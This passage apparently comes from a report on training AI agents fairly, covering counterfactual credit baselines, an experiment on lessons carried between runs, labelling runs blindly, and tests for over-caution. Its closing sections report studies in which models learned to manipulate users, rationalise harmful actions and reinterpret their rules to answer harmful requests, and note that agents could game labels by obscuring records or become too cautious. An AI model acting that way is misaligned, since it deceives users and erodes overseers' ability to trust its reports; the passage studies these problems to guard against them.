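Unlike the ending of one real incident, the simulated outcomes show what is likely to follow, and the simulator doesn't have to rely on what the chatbot says. A reviewer who is bad at judging odds could get the same help by looking at 20 simulated nights after a checked switch, one of which ends in lost data. That would improve the forecast without punishing the agent for bad luck. The simulator should draw on the company's records and not on the agent's description, or the agent could learn to influence the results. Liang and colleagues add that tasks with many stages may need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

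### Separating skill from luck

Developers who do train on results can remove some of the effect of luck by choosing what to compare each result with. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays a football match badly but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A simple learning method reinforces everything Alice did because her team won.

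The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, the result expected before the action, from the actual result and train only on the difference. But Alice had never met Megan, so her baseline is an even chance of winning, and she still gets too much credit. Mesnard and colleagues add facts that became known later, such as Megan's skill, to the baseline. Given that skill, a win was nearly certain, so Alice gets almost no credit for it.

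Suppose that after checking the backup, the database agent switches half the time and slows the writes half the time. The average loss is 25. The agent did not cause the backup to be really out of date or not, so the baseline may include that fact.

| After a checked switch | Ordinary baseline | Credit | Baseline that includes the state of the backup | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup current, loss of 0 | Loss of 25 | +25 | Loss of 15 | +15 |
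| Backup out of date, loss of 400 | Loss of 25 | −375 | Loss of 215 | −185 |

If the backup is out of date, the baseline is halfway between the 400 lost by switching and the 30 lost on average by slowing the writes. The average credit for switching is +5 with either baseline, but the better one halves the penalty for switching to an out-of-date backup, so the model needs fewer runs to learn the same thing.

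The baseline may include later facts only if the action did not cause them. If the developer included the data loss, the expected loss on such a night would be 400 and the credit would be zero, so even a blind switch that destroyed data would go unpunished.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tested a related idea in an artificial task of 100 steps. The agent's early choice led either to a branch where its last action decided the reward or to one where chance did. The method compared each action with an alternative under the same random disturbances, so the disturbances cancelled out. It beat all the other methods tested when noise was heavy, but several of them did as well or better when there was no noise.

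None of these methods can determine whether an agent had permission. They give a fairer estimate of what an action contributed to the reward, so if the reward leaves out the approval rule, they will more efficiently train the model to ignore that rule.

### Lessons from one unlucky run

A verdict can also change an agent's behavior without training. Many agents write down lessons from past runs and read them before the next one. Nakayashiki's experiment with 256 small worlds and two interchangeable tools tested whether such lessons carry the effects of bad luck into later runs.

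The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Eleven models took part, and whenever a model chose a tool, it could see the full record, in which the better tool was still clearly ahead. Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before collecting the 90,084 answers.

| Note in memory after the better tool failed by chance | Sessions that chose the worse tool |
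|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson from a successful run | 0.4% |
| A lesson from the failed run | 11.6% |
| The same, with a reminder to judge the decision on what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| A lesson written under one neutral instruction for successes and failures | 3.1% |

The average combines very different results across models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading a lesson from the failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. One of Claude Opus 5.5's lessons included the line "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". One of Qwen's lessons was to try the other tool if the first one failed during a run, and in the next session Qwen took this as a reason to start with the other tool.

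Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The lesson's effect was only about 4 percentage points when the record described failures as independent one-off events, but about 18 points when it didn't. Without that information, a session could fairly suspect that the tool had developed a fault.

Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, sessions chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests, but did not test, that the standard instruction after a failure causes the difference, because it asks the model why the run failed and how to prevent that. Many incident forms ask the same questions. The neutral instruction also let the writer say that nothing needed to change, and a company could add that option to its form.

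Neither remedy worked for every model. With Mistral Large 4, the rate was 16.9% without a remedy, 18.4% with the reminder and 15.2% with the neutral instruction. Nakayashiki also tested the remedies only on failures that didn't mean a tool was broken, so they might make agents slower to notice one that is. The experiment covers one lesson, read once, in an invented setting, so it provides little evidence about what happens when lessons accumulate over months.

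### Choosing and labelling the runs

The company should choose which runs to label without looking at how they ended. In the earlier calculation, the agent skipped the check on 200 of 1,000 switches, and 100 of the 1,000 lost data. Labelling only the losses would cover 60 of the 200 skipped checks and miss the other 140. If the company wants to label every loss, it can add a random tenth of the other 900 runs and count each of those ten times. It also needs to label nights when the agent followed the protocol, because if the only labels are penalties for deviating, the model can easily avoid them by doing nothing.

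Each run then gets separate labels for the decision and the result. These ratings are invented and use the scale from −3 to 3.

| Run | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and switched, data intact | 0 | −1 |
| Checked and switched, data lost | −400 | −1 |
| Switched without checking, data intact | 0 | −2 |
| Switched without checking, data lost | −400 | −2 |
| Slowed the writes, outage followed | −110 | 2 |

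The decision label comes from the blind rating and is used to train the step at which the agent committed itself. The results, averaged over many runs, show whether the company estimated the odds correctly. Cao and colleagues combine the two differently, setting the reward to zero if a run fails any of their checks. They admit that this treats every violation as equally serious. A graded deduction would penalize a chatty remark less than a blind switch.

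If blind reviewers disagree about whether a decision was right or wrong, the company should leave it unlabelled. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping 10% of individual labels lowered a model's score by 3 to 5 points. If a gap in the log leaves it unclear whether the agent checked the backup, the two possible ratings are −1 and −2. The company could safely train against switching without approval, but not against skipping a check that the agent may have made. Leaving out doubtful runs could let an agent escape bad labels by making its record unclear, so the company should treat any gap the agent caused as a separate fault.

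The labels need rechecking as the model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI checker caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Adding more AI judges helps less than adding independent ones would, since another study found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes.

To test for over-caution, the company should hold some situations out of training. These should include routine jobs that need no permission, and nights when the agent can't slow the writes and the company has decided in advance that a checked switch is right. If the agent handled 50 of 60 such nights well before training and only 30 afterwards, training on the labels has made it too cautious, even if it now breaks few rules.

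Models can also learn to justify actions that earn a reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models' reasoning nearly always defended harmful actions as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the situation. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), the reward conflicted with written rules the model was given, and such biased reasoning increased steadily during training. It appeared whether the reward favoured risky choices or safe ones.

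*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found the same in models whose rules came from earlier training. When the researchers rewarded them for answering harmful requests, the models interpreted their rules so narrowly that the rules no longer applied. This was visible in the chain of thought, so a monitor could look for it. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its own models after the 2026 incidents, so the problem also occurs outside experiments.

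A label based on the agent's explanation would directly reward the agent for explaining its decisions well. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain itself before the overseer gives approval, but warn that this makes cheating within a single step more likely. The company can check for this problem by having two groups of blind reviewers rate the same decisions. Both groups see the instructions, actions and tool results, but only one sees the agent's reasoning. If training raises only that group's ratings, the model has become better at explaining its decisions without making better ones.
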